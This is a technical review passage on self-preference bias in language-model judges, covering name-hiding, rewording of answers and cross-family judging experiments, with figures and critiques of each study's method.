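The clearest demonstration of name-hiding comes from debates between copies of the same model, where there is no difference in authorship for the text to reveal. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had each copy answer a question, see its own answer beside another copy's, and then answer again. They looked at cases where the two answers differed and subtracted the chance that a copy kept its own answer from the chance that it switched to its peer's. Their model splits this gap, Δ, into two parts:

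$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{A}$$

The α terms measure how strongly the copy already supported each answer, the w terms are the extra weight each answer gets from the label "peer" or "self", and A is the total weight across all possible answers. Because the copies are identical, the α terms cancel out on average, and any remaining gap comes from the labels. Qwen2.5-32B deferred heavily to its peer on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, with a gap of 0.608, compared with 0.024 without the labels.

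Hiding the labels removed nearly all of the bias here because the labels were the only thing that distinguished the authors. The bias was also in the opposite direction from the bias in the story experiment. Debaters revise answers while judges grade them, so the label "own" may not have the same effect in both tasks. Still, labels can bias results in either direction, which is a good reason to leave them out.

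Details that an evaluator might not think of as labels can also reveal authorship. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three frontier models the same documents under different filenames, and their scores changed. The judges did not consistently prefer filenames that pointed to themselves or to a rival. The direction and size of the change depended on both the document and the name, so an evaluator could not remove the effect by subtracting a fixed correction. Phrases such as "your previous draft" also reveal authorship, and they are common in self-refinement, where a model criticises and revises its own work. Removing such filenames and phrases takes very little effort and leaves the answers intact. For this reason, *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which models grade one another, uses hidden names and a random answer order as its main condition.

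Hiding or changing the author's name does not make an answer anonymous. In *Forty Questions* (2026), forty one-word answers were enough to identify which of 94 models had produced them 92.5% of the time. A simple classifier that compared each list of story selections with the others named the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Judges still showed no overall preference for their own lists, so a detectable pattern does not by itself produce bias.

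Chae and colleagues take that result as evidence against the idea that judges favour what is familiar, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But the sentences came from a fixed pool, and a sentence is equally predictable to a judge whichever model selected it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about familiar wording, which was present in the medical answers but not in the story selections. Hiding names cannot remove whatever attracted judges to their own medical answers, since it was still there when every name had been removed.

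## Experiments that reword the answers before judging

Whatever led the medical judges to prefer their own answers must be in the text, and rewording is meant to remove it. Experimenters have reworded the judge's answer, its rival's answer, and both. The effect depends heavily on which answer they edit. Judges favoured their own answers less after a small edit to those answers, but more after a paraphrase of the rival's answer.

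### Changing two words in the judge's answer

Mahbub and Feng needed questions with known answers to tell harmful votes from legitimate ones. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average around 4,200 words. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered 2,086 of these questions, each time choosing one of four options and giving a short reason. The same models then acted as judges. Each judge saw the passage, the question and two answers, one correct and one wrong, and picked the one it considered correct. It judged each pair in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

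The test of the remedy is the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong, because every vote for itself is then harmful. In a separate conversation, the experimenters also asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across about 6,700 of these cases, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63. But the judge could see which option each answer chose. A model that had picked option B, and would pick it again, could use the letter alone both to identify its answer and to vote for it, without noticing the style.

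The idea for the edit came from detectors of machine-written text. Some make small changes to a text and measure how far its probability drops under a given model, because the drop tends to be larger for text that the model wrote. Mahbub and Feng reasoned that small changes might also disrupt a judge's recognition of its own text. They had Llama-3.3-70B, which was not one of the judges, choose two words in the judge's answer and replace them with synonyms, and they left the rival's answer unchanged. They told Llama to avoid common words such as "the" and words that appeared in the question.

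After this edit, the five judges were more accurate on the pairs where their own answer was wrong. Their recognition of their own answers fell, most clearly among the stronger models. Four additional judges moved in the same direction:

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | After the edit | Recognition of its own answers | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
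| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

These gains are modest. Even after the edit, three of the four judges voted for their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

The gains in accuracy also don't match the losses in recognition. Mistral-Small gained the most accuracy, although it hardly ever recognised its own answers before the edit and its recognition fell by only about one point. GPT-OSS lost nearly three times as much recognition and gained less than half as much accuracy. Four judges are too few to settle the matter, and the recognition figures cover all pairs rather than only those where the judge was wrong. But if the edit worked by hiding authorship, it should do little for a judge that could not identify its own answers anyway.

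A test on programming problems has the same gap. Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote solutions by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B in a different coding style without changing the comments, and the experimenters discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output changed. The two Llama models then judged their own incorrect solutions against correct ones from six other models. Accuracy rose or stayed the same against every rival. The largest gain came when Llama-3.3-70B judged itself against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%. Recognition did not fall in that comparison; it was 13.6% before the rewrite and 14.3% after. The samples appear to be small, since the accuracy figures fit 5 and 12 correct verdicts out of 22, and those for another rival fit a sample of only six.

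### Damage, noise and lost correct votes

A clumsy synonym could make an answer worse and give a judge good reason to vote against it, so Mahbub and Feng checked whether the edits had lowered quality. They gave the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and these judges changed their preferences much less than the judge whose own answer had been edited. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers with their edited versions, five people to each answer, without knowing which version was which. They showed no overall preference. If all 2,500 judgments were independent, the test would have detected a preference of more than about two percentage points either way. The five people rating the same answer probably tended to agree, so the test was less sensitive than that, but the result still makes a large loss of quality unlikely.

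Noise is harder to exclude. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer 73% of the time will improve if it starts voting at random. If a share n of its verdicts turns into coin tosses, its accuracy changes from a to

$$a' = (1-n)\,a + \tfrac{n}{2}$$

For Mistral-Small, a is 0.268. Setting n to 0.29 gives 0.335, which reproduces its entire reported improvement. The outside judges' results do not fully rule this out, because Mahbub and Feng compared those judges' total preference before and after the edit. An outside judge that was right on about half of these pairs would show almost no change in total, however many of its individual verdicts flipped.

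Discarding verdicts that depend on the order of the answers can also raise the score, even if the judge corrects none of its wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 27 of 100 pairs and wrong on 73, and the edit makes 15 of the wrong verdicts depend on the order. Those 15 pairs drop out, and accuracy rises from 27% to 27/85, or 32%.

Noise alone does not explain all the results, though. GLM-4.5-Air was already right more than half the time, so random voting would have lowered its accuracy, but it rose by more than three points. Mahbub and Feng also measured accuracy over all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was correct. Noise should lower this figure for any judge that usually votes correctly, yet it rose for six of the nine judges.

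But these overall figures do not look like the effect of a cure for self-preference. The change in accuracy ranged from +5.35% for Llama-3.1-8B to −2.80% for DeepSeek-V3. Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference mainly in the three larger models of their original five, but two of those, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick, became less accurate overall, and the third, Llama-4-Scout, improved by only 0.49%. Llama-3.1-8B, which gained the most, was one of the weaker models that tended to underrate their own answers.

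After synonym replacement, Mistral-Small's accuracy rose by nearly seven points where its own answer was wrong but slipped by 0.26% overall, so it must have done worse where its own answer was right. The edit seems to have made it less likely to vote for its own answer, whether or not that answer was right. Mahbub and Feng nonetheless consider synonym replacement a stable method. They contrast it with steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it judges and, by their account, reversed roughly half of a judge's correct votes for itself.

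### How much self-preference there was to remove

The same QuALITY questions later gave Roytburg and colleagues a way to estimate how much of this bias had anything to do with authorship. They applied the evaluator quality baseline described earlier to three of the original judges, with more than 2,000 wrong answers from each:

| Judge | Average support for its own wrong answer | Surplus over other models' wrong answers |
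|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

The two smaller judges supported other models' wrong answers more than their own, so by this measure they have no self-preference for rewording to remove. They vote for wrong answers because they cannot identify the right one. The accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B gained from replacing two words with synonyms must therefore have a cause other than reduced favouritism.

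Llama-4-Scout shows self-preference, and its surplus is statistically significant. But hiding authorship from it perfectly would reduce its support for its own wrong answers only from 35.3% to about 28.8%. That support was 25.4% against correct answers from Llama-4-Maverick and 52.7% against correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B, while the surplus stayed between 5.8 and 8.0 points against all four rivals. So the quality of the rival's answer, or of its explanation, accounts for most of the variation, and authorship adds a small and fairly constant amount.

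Rewording may not be able to remove even those 6.5 points in full. Each question has three wrong options, so the substitute answer may give a different one from Scout's. Scout would then favour its own answer because it still judges that option correct, which rewording would not change. As explained earlier, the baseline can also err in the other direction.

The re-analysis also leaves out the cases where rewording might help most, because Roytburg and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick only as rivals, not as judges. They did not apply the baseline to reworded answers either. Researchers could do this by making the same kind of edit to the judge's wrong answer and to the substitute, then checking whether the surplus shrinks. An edit that only makes verdicts noisier would affect both answers, while one that hides authorship should reduce support only for the judge's own answer.

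### Paraphrasing the rival's answer

Since changing two words had helped, Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer. They expected self-preference to fall further, but judges recognised their own answers more often and were more likely to vote for them when those answers were wrong.

Their explanation is that a judge can favour an answer for its style or for its content. Once both answers share a style, it chooses the one whose content it agrees with, which is usually its own. In the earlier 17 × 6 example, Qwen could rewrite Llama's working in its own words, but the answer would still be 102, and Qwen would still judge it wrong.

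This explains why self-preference survived the paraphrase, but it explains less well why self-preference grew. Before the paraphrase, the judge had two reasons to prefer its own answer, which was written in its style and matched its beliefs. Removing the style advantage should have weakened the preference or left it unchanged. For the preference to grow, shared belief would have to become more influential when style no longer distinguishes the answers, and the experiment does not test that directly.

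A simpler possibility is that editing an answer makes the judge less likely to choose it. In both tests, the judge supported the edited answer less. In the synonym test this was the judge's own answer, edited by another model, and in the paraphrasing test it was the rival's answer, edited by the judge. A model asked to restate an argument it considers wrong might well weaken it by dropping a detail from the passage or adding a hedge. For the synonyms, the human ratings and outside judges count against this explanation. Mahbub and Feng report no such checks for the paraphrases, which change far more of the text.

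The result also fits poorly with the theory that judges favour predictable text. Putting a rival's answer in the judge's own words should make it more predictable to the judge, and so more attractive. Any such advantage was too small to offset whatever pushed the judges the other way. The theory could still hold if the rival's answer was improbable because it gave an option the judge had rejected when answering the question.

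Mahbub and Feng then tested whether a familiar style could outweigh a judge's belief about which answer was correct. They paired the judge's chosen option with reasoning written by the rival, and the rival's option with reasoning written by the judge. If the judge switched to the rival's option, style had outweighed belief. The three larger models became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the explanation for it. The two smaller models instead became more likely to keep their own wrong option when the rival had written the explanation for it. In most cases, though, the judges did not change their choice, so belief usually outweighed style.

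Mahbub and Feng take the behaviour of the larger models as evidence that these models recognise and favour their own writing. The judges could instead be choosing the more convincing explanation. Stronger models usually write more convincing explanations than weaker ones, so a judge that ignored authorship would produce both patterns. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length. To separate the two accounts, outside judges would need to rate the swapped explanations, as they did the synonym edits.

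### Rewriting both answers

The usual proposal is to have a neutral model reword every answer before the judge sees it. Mahbub and Feng changed only one answer at a time and left changing both for future work. Their reversal is therefore little evidence for or against this proposal.

Chen, Wang and colleagues came closer to the proposal. They took 500 requests from AlpacaEval and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "humorous" or "attractive". They measured bias against a panel's verdicts, as before. Because DeepSeek-V3 had done the rewriting, they dropped it from the panel, which left GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash. They report these examples:

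| Judge | New style | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base model) | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |

Bias fell in every row but never disappeared. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that style is part of the cause and that content may be too. The figures cannot show which style reduces bias more, because each style was tested with different judges.

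The drops in bias for the two large models are too small to rely on. Qwen2.5-72B's drop of 0.8 points amounts to four requests out of 500. The choice of panel matters at least as much as rewriting the answers. With DeepSeek-V3 still on the panel, the same researchers had reported biases of 0.4 and 21.6 points for the two Llama base models, compared with 3.3 and 18.7 in the table. Both pairs add up to 22.0, as expected if only the panel changed, because any win rate one model in a pair loses goes to the other. Removing one panel member therefore moved Llama-3.1-70B's bias by 2.9 points, while rewriting the answers moved it by 1.9.

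Adding the two biases together avoids this problem because the panel cancels out. The sum measures how far apart the two judges' grades are on the same answers, with each judge favouring its own. It fell from 22.0 to 8.6 points for the Llama pair and from 10.4 to 7.1 for the Qwen pair. The Llama result is large enough to take seriously, but its judges are base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and evaluators would rarely use them as judges. Both pairs also consist of a large and a small model from the same family, whose styles may be closer than those of two unrelated models.

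Rewriting can also lower the measured bias without making any judge fairer, by narrowing the quality gap between the answers. Suppose the panel gives a weak model's answers 30% of the wins, while the weak model, acting as judge, picks at random and gives them 50%. Its bias appears to be 20 points. If DeepSeek-V3 polishes the weak answers and the panel then gives them 42%, the apparent bias drops to 8 points, although the judge still picks at random.

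Chen, Wang and colleagues checked whether rewriting had kept the content. They used a separate model to turn Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's original and rewritten answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and plotted both sets. The two sets largely overlapped, which suggests that the answers stayed on the same subject. But an answer that lost one crucial caveat, or gained a joke in the wrong place, would appear in much the same place on the plot. The check also doesn't show whether the rewrite made weaker models' answers better.

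Code allows a stricter test because the experimenter can run it to check whether rewriting has changed what it does. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) applied a fixed set of rules to solutions to 257 short Python problems. The rules removed comments, docstrings (written descriptions of what a function does) and type annotations, gave local variables neutral names such as v0 and v1, and standardised the layout. The rewritten solutions passed their tests at the same rate as the originals. No language model took part in the rewriting, so the code did not take on another model's style.

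Barkhordar and Thapa had two models judge the same pairs of unlabelled solutions, one from each model, and measured self-preference by comparing how often each judge chose the first model's work. This comparison cancels out any opinion the judges share about which solution is better. A third model judged the same pairs to show which of the two was responsible for any difference. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured its own solutions on the original code, and that preference disappeared on the standardised code. A classifier trained to identify authors could still tell most pairs of models apart, so standardising the code removed the cues that influenced the judge but left others.

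The same experiments cast doubt on whether recognition tests measure self-recognition. GPT-5 identified its own code in 81.9% of pairs with Grok 4 Fast, but a rule that always chose the longer solution was right in 97.5% of them. Claude Haiku was right 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions were mostly shorter than its own, and 31.5% of the time against GPT-5, whose solutions were mostly longer. Most of these models seem to have chosen whichever solution was longer and better documented as their own. If judges also prefer such solutions, recognition and preference will be correlated even if neither causes the other, which may partly explain Mahbub and Feng's correlation.

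The result for Claude Haiku is the best evidence that standardising both answers can work, but it covers only one judge on short programming problems. Standardising also removes comments and clear variable names, which help people read the code, and the tests do not measure this loss. An evaluator who wants to compare readability has to leave them in.

For prose, no published experiment appears to have had a third-party model rewrite both answers in a plain style and then had human readers check how the rewriting affected their quality. The choice of rewriter would matter. Barkhordar and Thapa point to earlier work in which paraphrasing made the original author harder to identify but left the paraphraser's own style on the text. A rewriter from the judge's family could therefore make every answer look familiar to the judge, and one from a candidate's family might change that candidate's answers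 the least.

Experimenters should also track answer length. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, judges' self-preference grew with the length of their own outputs on a medical and a programming benchmark. A rewriter that shortens everything might therefore reduce bias by making the answers easier to judge rather than by hiding who wrote them. That would still be useful, but evaluators could get the same effect more easily by limiting answer length from the start.

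### Clues that survive a change of wording

Recent models are much better at identifying authors than the ones in these experiments, so light edits probably hide less from them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers and asked frontier models to name each text's developer without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A year earlier, in the experiments by Bai and colleagues, models choosing from a list of ten authors did no better than chance.

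The tasks differ, since naming a developer is easier than naming an exact model. The newer prompt also made the models list features of the text, with quotations, before they answered. A judge asked only which answer is better may not look for such features, but they could still influence its choice. In their explanations, the models associated Gemini with clichés and invented quotations, and replacing two words with synonyms would not hide these habits. Telling a judge to ignore authorship does not reliably prevent self-preference either. Ansari and colleagues told their medical judges not to infer which model wrote an answer, and every judge still favoured its own.

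A complete rewrite would hide more of an answer's origin, but not all of it. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. They tested models on documents whose ideas came from a person but whose prose an AI model had written, rewritten or polished. Claude Fable 5.2 still attributed the ideas to a human in 99.3% of cases. Some of the documents had been only lightly edited, which makes the task easier. Even so, the choice of what to say can reveal something about the writer after a model has changed the wording. If this also holds when one model rewrites another's answer, the treatments a paraphrased medical answer lists first or the warnings it includes might still reveal which model wrote the original.

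Chae and colleagues found with their story selections that such a clue does not necessarily produce bias. But those selections contained no reasoning for a judge to agree or disagree with. Most real answers contain reasoning, and a paraphrase has to preserve it.

Models from different families can also write in similar styles. Desai and colleagues found that models usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. They suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. If a Claude judge favours prose that reads like Claude's, it may favour Kimi's as well.

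## Comparisons of judges from the same and from other model families

Using a judge from another model family has an advantage over paraphrasing because it leaves the answers unchanged. How much bias this removes depends on how strongly judges favour their own family and on whether the new judge favours one of the candidates for other reasons.

### Same-family preference in four open-weight families

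Awuni and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. The experiment produced 9,312 judgments from 194 open-ended prompts, six pairings of families, two answer orders and four judges. The judges in the main run were the larger models of each family, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and none graded its own answers.

A family with average answers should receive 50% of the points. The table shows how much more each family received from its own judge than from the other three.

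| Candidate family | Share of points from its own family's judge | Average share from the other three judges | Same-family lift (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points (0.7 to 6.0) |

The overall lift was 6.7 points. For scale, Awuni and colleagues compared it with the gaps in win rate between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard in May 2026. The median gap was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than the lift. Leaderboard win rates are a different quantity from the lift, so this doesn't mean that changing the judge would reorder the leaderboard.

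Part of the lift may come from differences in how consistent the judges are. Swapping the order of the answers changed the Qwen judge's verdict in 42.1% of pairs and the Gemma judge's in 78.8%. A consistent judge gives a strong family more points than an inconsistent judge does, even if neither is biased towards any family, and Qwen had both the strongest answers and the most consistent judge. As a rough estimate, if a judge's ability to separate the families is proportional to its share of stable verdicts, differences in consistency would account for about 2.5 points of Qwen's 7.6-point lift, but only about 1 point of the 6.7-point lift overall.

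The size of the lift also depends on which judges are included. Removing the Qwen judge reduced it to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge left it between 7.1 and 9.1. Across 72 versions of the analysis, which varied the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

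In one repeat, the smaller model of each family judged a third of the prompts at full numerical precision, and the overall lift was 6.6 points. The lifts for Gemma and Yi remained clearly above zero, but those for Qwen and Llama did not. If no large judge graded its own text in the main run, the small models presumably wrote the answers, so each small judge in the repeat was grading its own answers. The lift still did not grow, so writing the answer may add little to a judge's existing preference for its family, although small judges may also be too erratic to reveal the difference.

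### Checking the preference against human labels

Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family controls for that family's average strength, but the Qwen judge might still favour Qwen's answers on exactly the prompts where they are better, while the other judges fail to detect this. To test this, Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers in language processing to label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher for careless labelling, under criteria set in advance, and kept the 266 pairs on which the other two agreed. They could match 248 of these with verdicts from all four judges.

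They then fitted a regression that predicts how much support a candidate receives, with one term for whether the judge belongs to the candidate's family. On the term's log-odds scale, a value of 0.3 turns an even contest into a 57% chance of winning. The same-family term was 0.370 on the human-labelled pairs, and it rose slightly, to 0.382, when the human verdict was added to the regression. It should have shrunk if judges favoured their family's answers because those answers were better.

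The control is useful because the labels came from outside the panel of models, but it is coarse. The two researchers agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, and a label of "A", "B" or "tie" cannot capture a small difference in quality. The test also leaves out the pairs they disagreed on, where such differences probably matter most. Still, the human label predicted the judges' votes, so it was not just noise, and controlling for it did not reduce the same-family term.

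After adjusting for human ratings, Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models from their own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found the same bias when judges only had to decide whether an answer met a list of yes-or-no criteria, which leaves less room for taste than choosing a favourite.

### How much of the preference comes from predictable text

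Wataoka and colleagues described a tendency of judges to favor predictable text. To test whether this could explain self-preference, Awuni and colleagues gave each judge the first 400 characters of every answer and recorded the probability it assigned to each token (a word or word fragment). The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family, a typical probability of about 50%, and −1.38 for text from other families, or about 25%.

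They then added this advantage to the regression, measured as how much more predictable the judge found one answer than its rival. On the full data, this reduced the same-family term by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A candidate judged by its own family would win an otherwise even contest about 57% of the time under the first estimate and 53% under the second.

The regression cannot show that predictability causes 61% of same-family preference, because shared ideas about what a good answer contains could produce the same result. Two Qwen models learned from similar data, so they probably share such ideas as well as habits of wording. If only the shared ideas affected the judge's vote, Qwen's answers would still be more predictable to the Qwen judge and would still win more often with it. Predictability would therefore correlate with winning, and adding it to the regression would shrink the same-family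 term, even though making an answer more predictable without changing its ideas would not win it more votes.

Predictable text may also be better in ways that deserve a higher score, such as clarity. In that case, part of the drop would reflect differences in quality that the other controls missed.

The log-odds scale creates a further problem. Suppose a family bonus always multiplies a candidate's odds of winning by four. The bonus raises its win rate from 50% to 80% on some prompts and from 20% to 50% on others. Averaged over equal numbers of both, the win rate rises from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only 3.4. A regression that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt will therefore report a larger bonus than one that does not, even though the true bonus is the same. The percentage change between the two estimates therefore cannot be read as an exact share of the bonus. With effects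 as small as the ones here, though, this distortion should be slight, and common causes such as shared ideas are a bigger concern.

The true share could also be higher than 61%, because the measure covers only the opening of each answer. A measure of the whole text might have accounted for more of the same-family term.

An experiment could settle this by changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Mahbub and Feng's test, in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer, comes closest so far. Paraphrasing should have made the answer more predictable to the judge, yet the judge supported it less. Nobody checked whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals, so the result doesn't rule out a role for predictability, but it makes 61% look high as an estimate of its effect.

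### Eight recent models on medical questions

The four open-weight families date from 2024, but the eight judges in the medical evaluation by Ansari and colleagues are much newer. The table shows how much each judge favoured its own unlabelled answers to the 620 clinical questions. The first two columns of ranks are based on the published biases and on how often each judge put its own answer above a rival's.

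| Judge | Average rank from the other seven judges | Average rank it gave itself | Bias (places) | Bias in consultations (places) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.76 |
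| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | +0.29 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | +0.22 |

If GPT-5.6 Sol were the only judge, its own answers would move from the middle of the field to near the top. This is a realistic danger, because a review cited by Ansari and colleagues found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical benchmarking. If Qwen 3.8 27B were the only judge, its answers would stay near the bottom. The benefit of changing the judge therefore depends on which judge is being replaced.

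The last column comes from 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played the doctor and a Mistral model, from a family outside the study, played the patient. The judges ranked the eight conversations at four lengths, from two turns to eight. The average bias was 0.58 places, about half as large as for the written answers, and it did not clearly change as the conversations got longer. The order of the judges by bias also differed between the two tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the less biased judges of written answers but among the more biased judges of consultations, so a judge that seems fair on one task may not be fair on another.

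The scoring instructions and the subject of the question made little difference to the bias. When the judges ranked answers to 100 questions without any criteria, the average bias was 1.26 places. It ranged from 0.91 in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, no more variation than chance would produce.

Because the physician review is still incomplete, these biases are measured against other models' verdicts, not doctors'. The GPT judges might favor their own answers for qualities that doctors would also favor. In that case, replacing the GPT judges would bring the verdicts closer to those of the other models but further from those of doctors.

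### Does a sibling model share the bias?

Using a different judge from the same model family, such as GPT-5.6 Terra to judge GPT-5.6 Sol, may not avoid self-preference. Ansari and colleagues tested for a family effect by comparing the ranks that a family's two judges gave to the family's two answers with the ranks from the other six judges. The family's judges ranked these answers 1.27 places higher, close to the 1.22 places by which a model favoured its own answers.

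The figure of 1.27 alone is not enough to tell whether a model favours its sibling, because half of the verdicts behind it are on the model's own answers and half are on its sibling's. A large preference for its own answers could raise the average even if the model treated its sibling like any other competitor. Ansari and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects for this reason.

Taken together, however, the two published figures allow a rough estimate. Let x be the number of places by which a model favours its own answer, and y the number by which its sibling favours that answer, both measured against the six judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two:

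$$\frac{x + y}{2} = 1.27$$

The figure for the exact model compares its verdict with those of seven outside judges. One of those seven is the sibling, whose favour improves their average rank for the answer by y/7:

$$x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22$$

Solving these gives x ≈ 1.4 and y ≈ 1.2. If siblings had been neutral, y would have been zero and the family figure about 0.6. The published averages therefore imply that a sibling favours an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it does.

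This is an average across four families, and the two GPT judges may account for much of it because their biases were by far the largest. The calculation also gives no margin of error for the sibling's share. Ansari and colleagues could check that share directly by leaving out each model's verdict on its own answers. Even so, the estimate fits the finding from the open-weight models, where judges favoured their family's answers without having written them. An evaluator who wants to avoid this bias should use a judge from a different family, not just a different model.

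### Cases where changing family barely altered the ranking

A family bias in the scores does not always affect which candidate comes out ahead. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had judges score 25 customer-service agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a customer's request. The agents were 14 models from six developers, most run at two settings, and another language model played the customer. The researchers also measured task completion independently of the judges, using a largely automatic check of results such as whether a booking had changed.

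Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored the conversations from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 scored them about 0.8 points lower on average, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the rest. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 was similarly 0.67 points wider for Claude agents. Yet the rankings from Opus and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

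Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that Opus favours its own family, but a comparison of two judges cannot show which one is biased. Opus may be too generous to Claude agents, or GPT-5.5 may be too harsh on them. The agents' actual success suggests that harshness is at least part of the explanation. The six Claude agents had an average rank of 5.5 by tasks completed, compared with 7.7 from Opus and 10.5 from GPT-5.5. Both judges underrated the Claude agents by this standard, but GPT-5.5 did so more, so replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 made the ranking of these agents less accurate. However, the judges also scored service quality and adherence to policy, so some of the difference from the ranking by tasks completed may be legitimate.

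The 0.75-point gap may also be partly a floor effect. Many of the other agents were weak and already scored near the bottom of the scale, so a stricter judge could not lower their scores much further. The Claude agents were stronger and had more points to lose. Comparing Claude agents with equally successful agents from other developers would avoid this problem.

Even a small family bias can matter when candidates perform similarly. Among pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, Opus preferred the less successful agent 31% of the time and GPT-5.5 39%. When the difference was larger, these rates were 0.9% and 7.6%. A shift of 0.75 points could also decide whether an agent passes a fixed score threshold, so Bodhwani and colleagues recommend checking such thresholds with a judge from another family.

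*User as Code* (Li, 2026) found even less effect on the ranking. The study compared seven systems that help a language model answer questions about a user's past conversations. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers for every system and judged them. To check for same-family bias, Li had Claude Opus 4.7 judge all 7,700 answers again, and the order of the seven systems stayed the same on both sets of questions.

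This is good evidence that the ranking of those systems does not depend on the judge, but weak evidence about family bias. Gemini wrote every candidate, so if the Gemini judge favored its own family equally across all seven systems, their order would not change. Such a bonus could still inflate their scores, and Claude did mark every system lower on one set of questions, by 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points. Li attributes the size of these drops to short or ambiguous answers, which a generous judge accepts and a strict one rejects. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a Gemini bonus that mattered most for borderline answers.

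The task also limits what a biased judge can do. These questions have known answers, such as the date someone lost a job, so a judge mostly decides whether two statements match. On the second set of questions, where the answers were more often exact phrases from the conversation, the two judges' totals differed by at most 1.6 points.

In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) gave judges a task that depended much more on taste. They trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to give writers useful feedback and asked larger models from the same three families to compare that feedback. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the majority decided. They report only minor biases towards particular families.

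That result need not conflict with the lifts of 3 to 8 points that Awuni and colleagues found in the same families. A lift of a few points matters when two candidates are evenly matched, but here they often differed greatly. On one collection of stories, the average ranks of the 14 feedback systems ran from 4.8 to 12.6. The majority vote also let two judges overrule a third that favoured its own family. The trained Gemma model came out ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and five human evaluators agreed, rating its feedback 3.69 out of 5 against 3.19 for Gemini's. That win can therefore be explained without favouritism by the Gemma judge.

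### A judge from a third family may still prefer one candidate

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare a Qwen answer with a Yi answer and chooses a Llama judge. The judge has no family member in the contest, but it is neutral only if it gives Qwen and Yi the same amount of extra support. In the notation used earlier for a judge's extra support for a candidate, this means

$$\gamma_{\text{Llama, Qwen}} = \gamma_{\text{Llama, Yi}}$$

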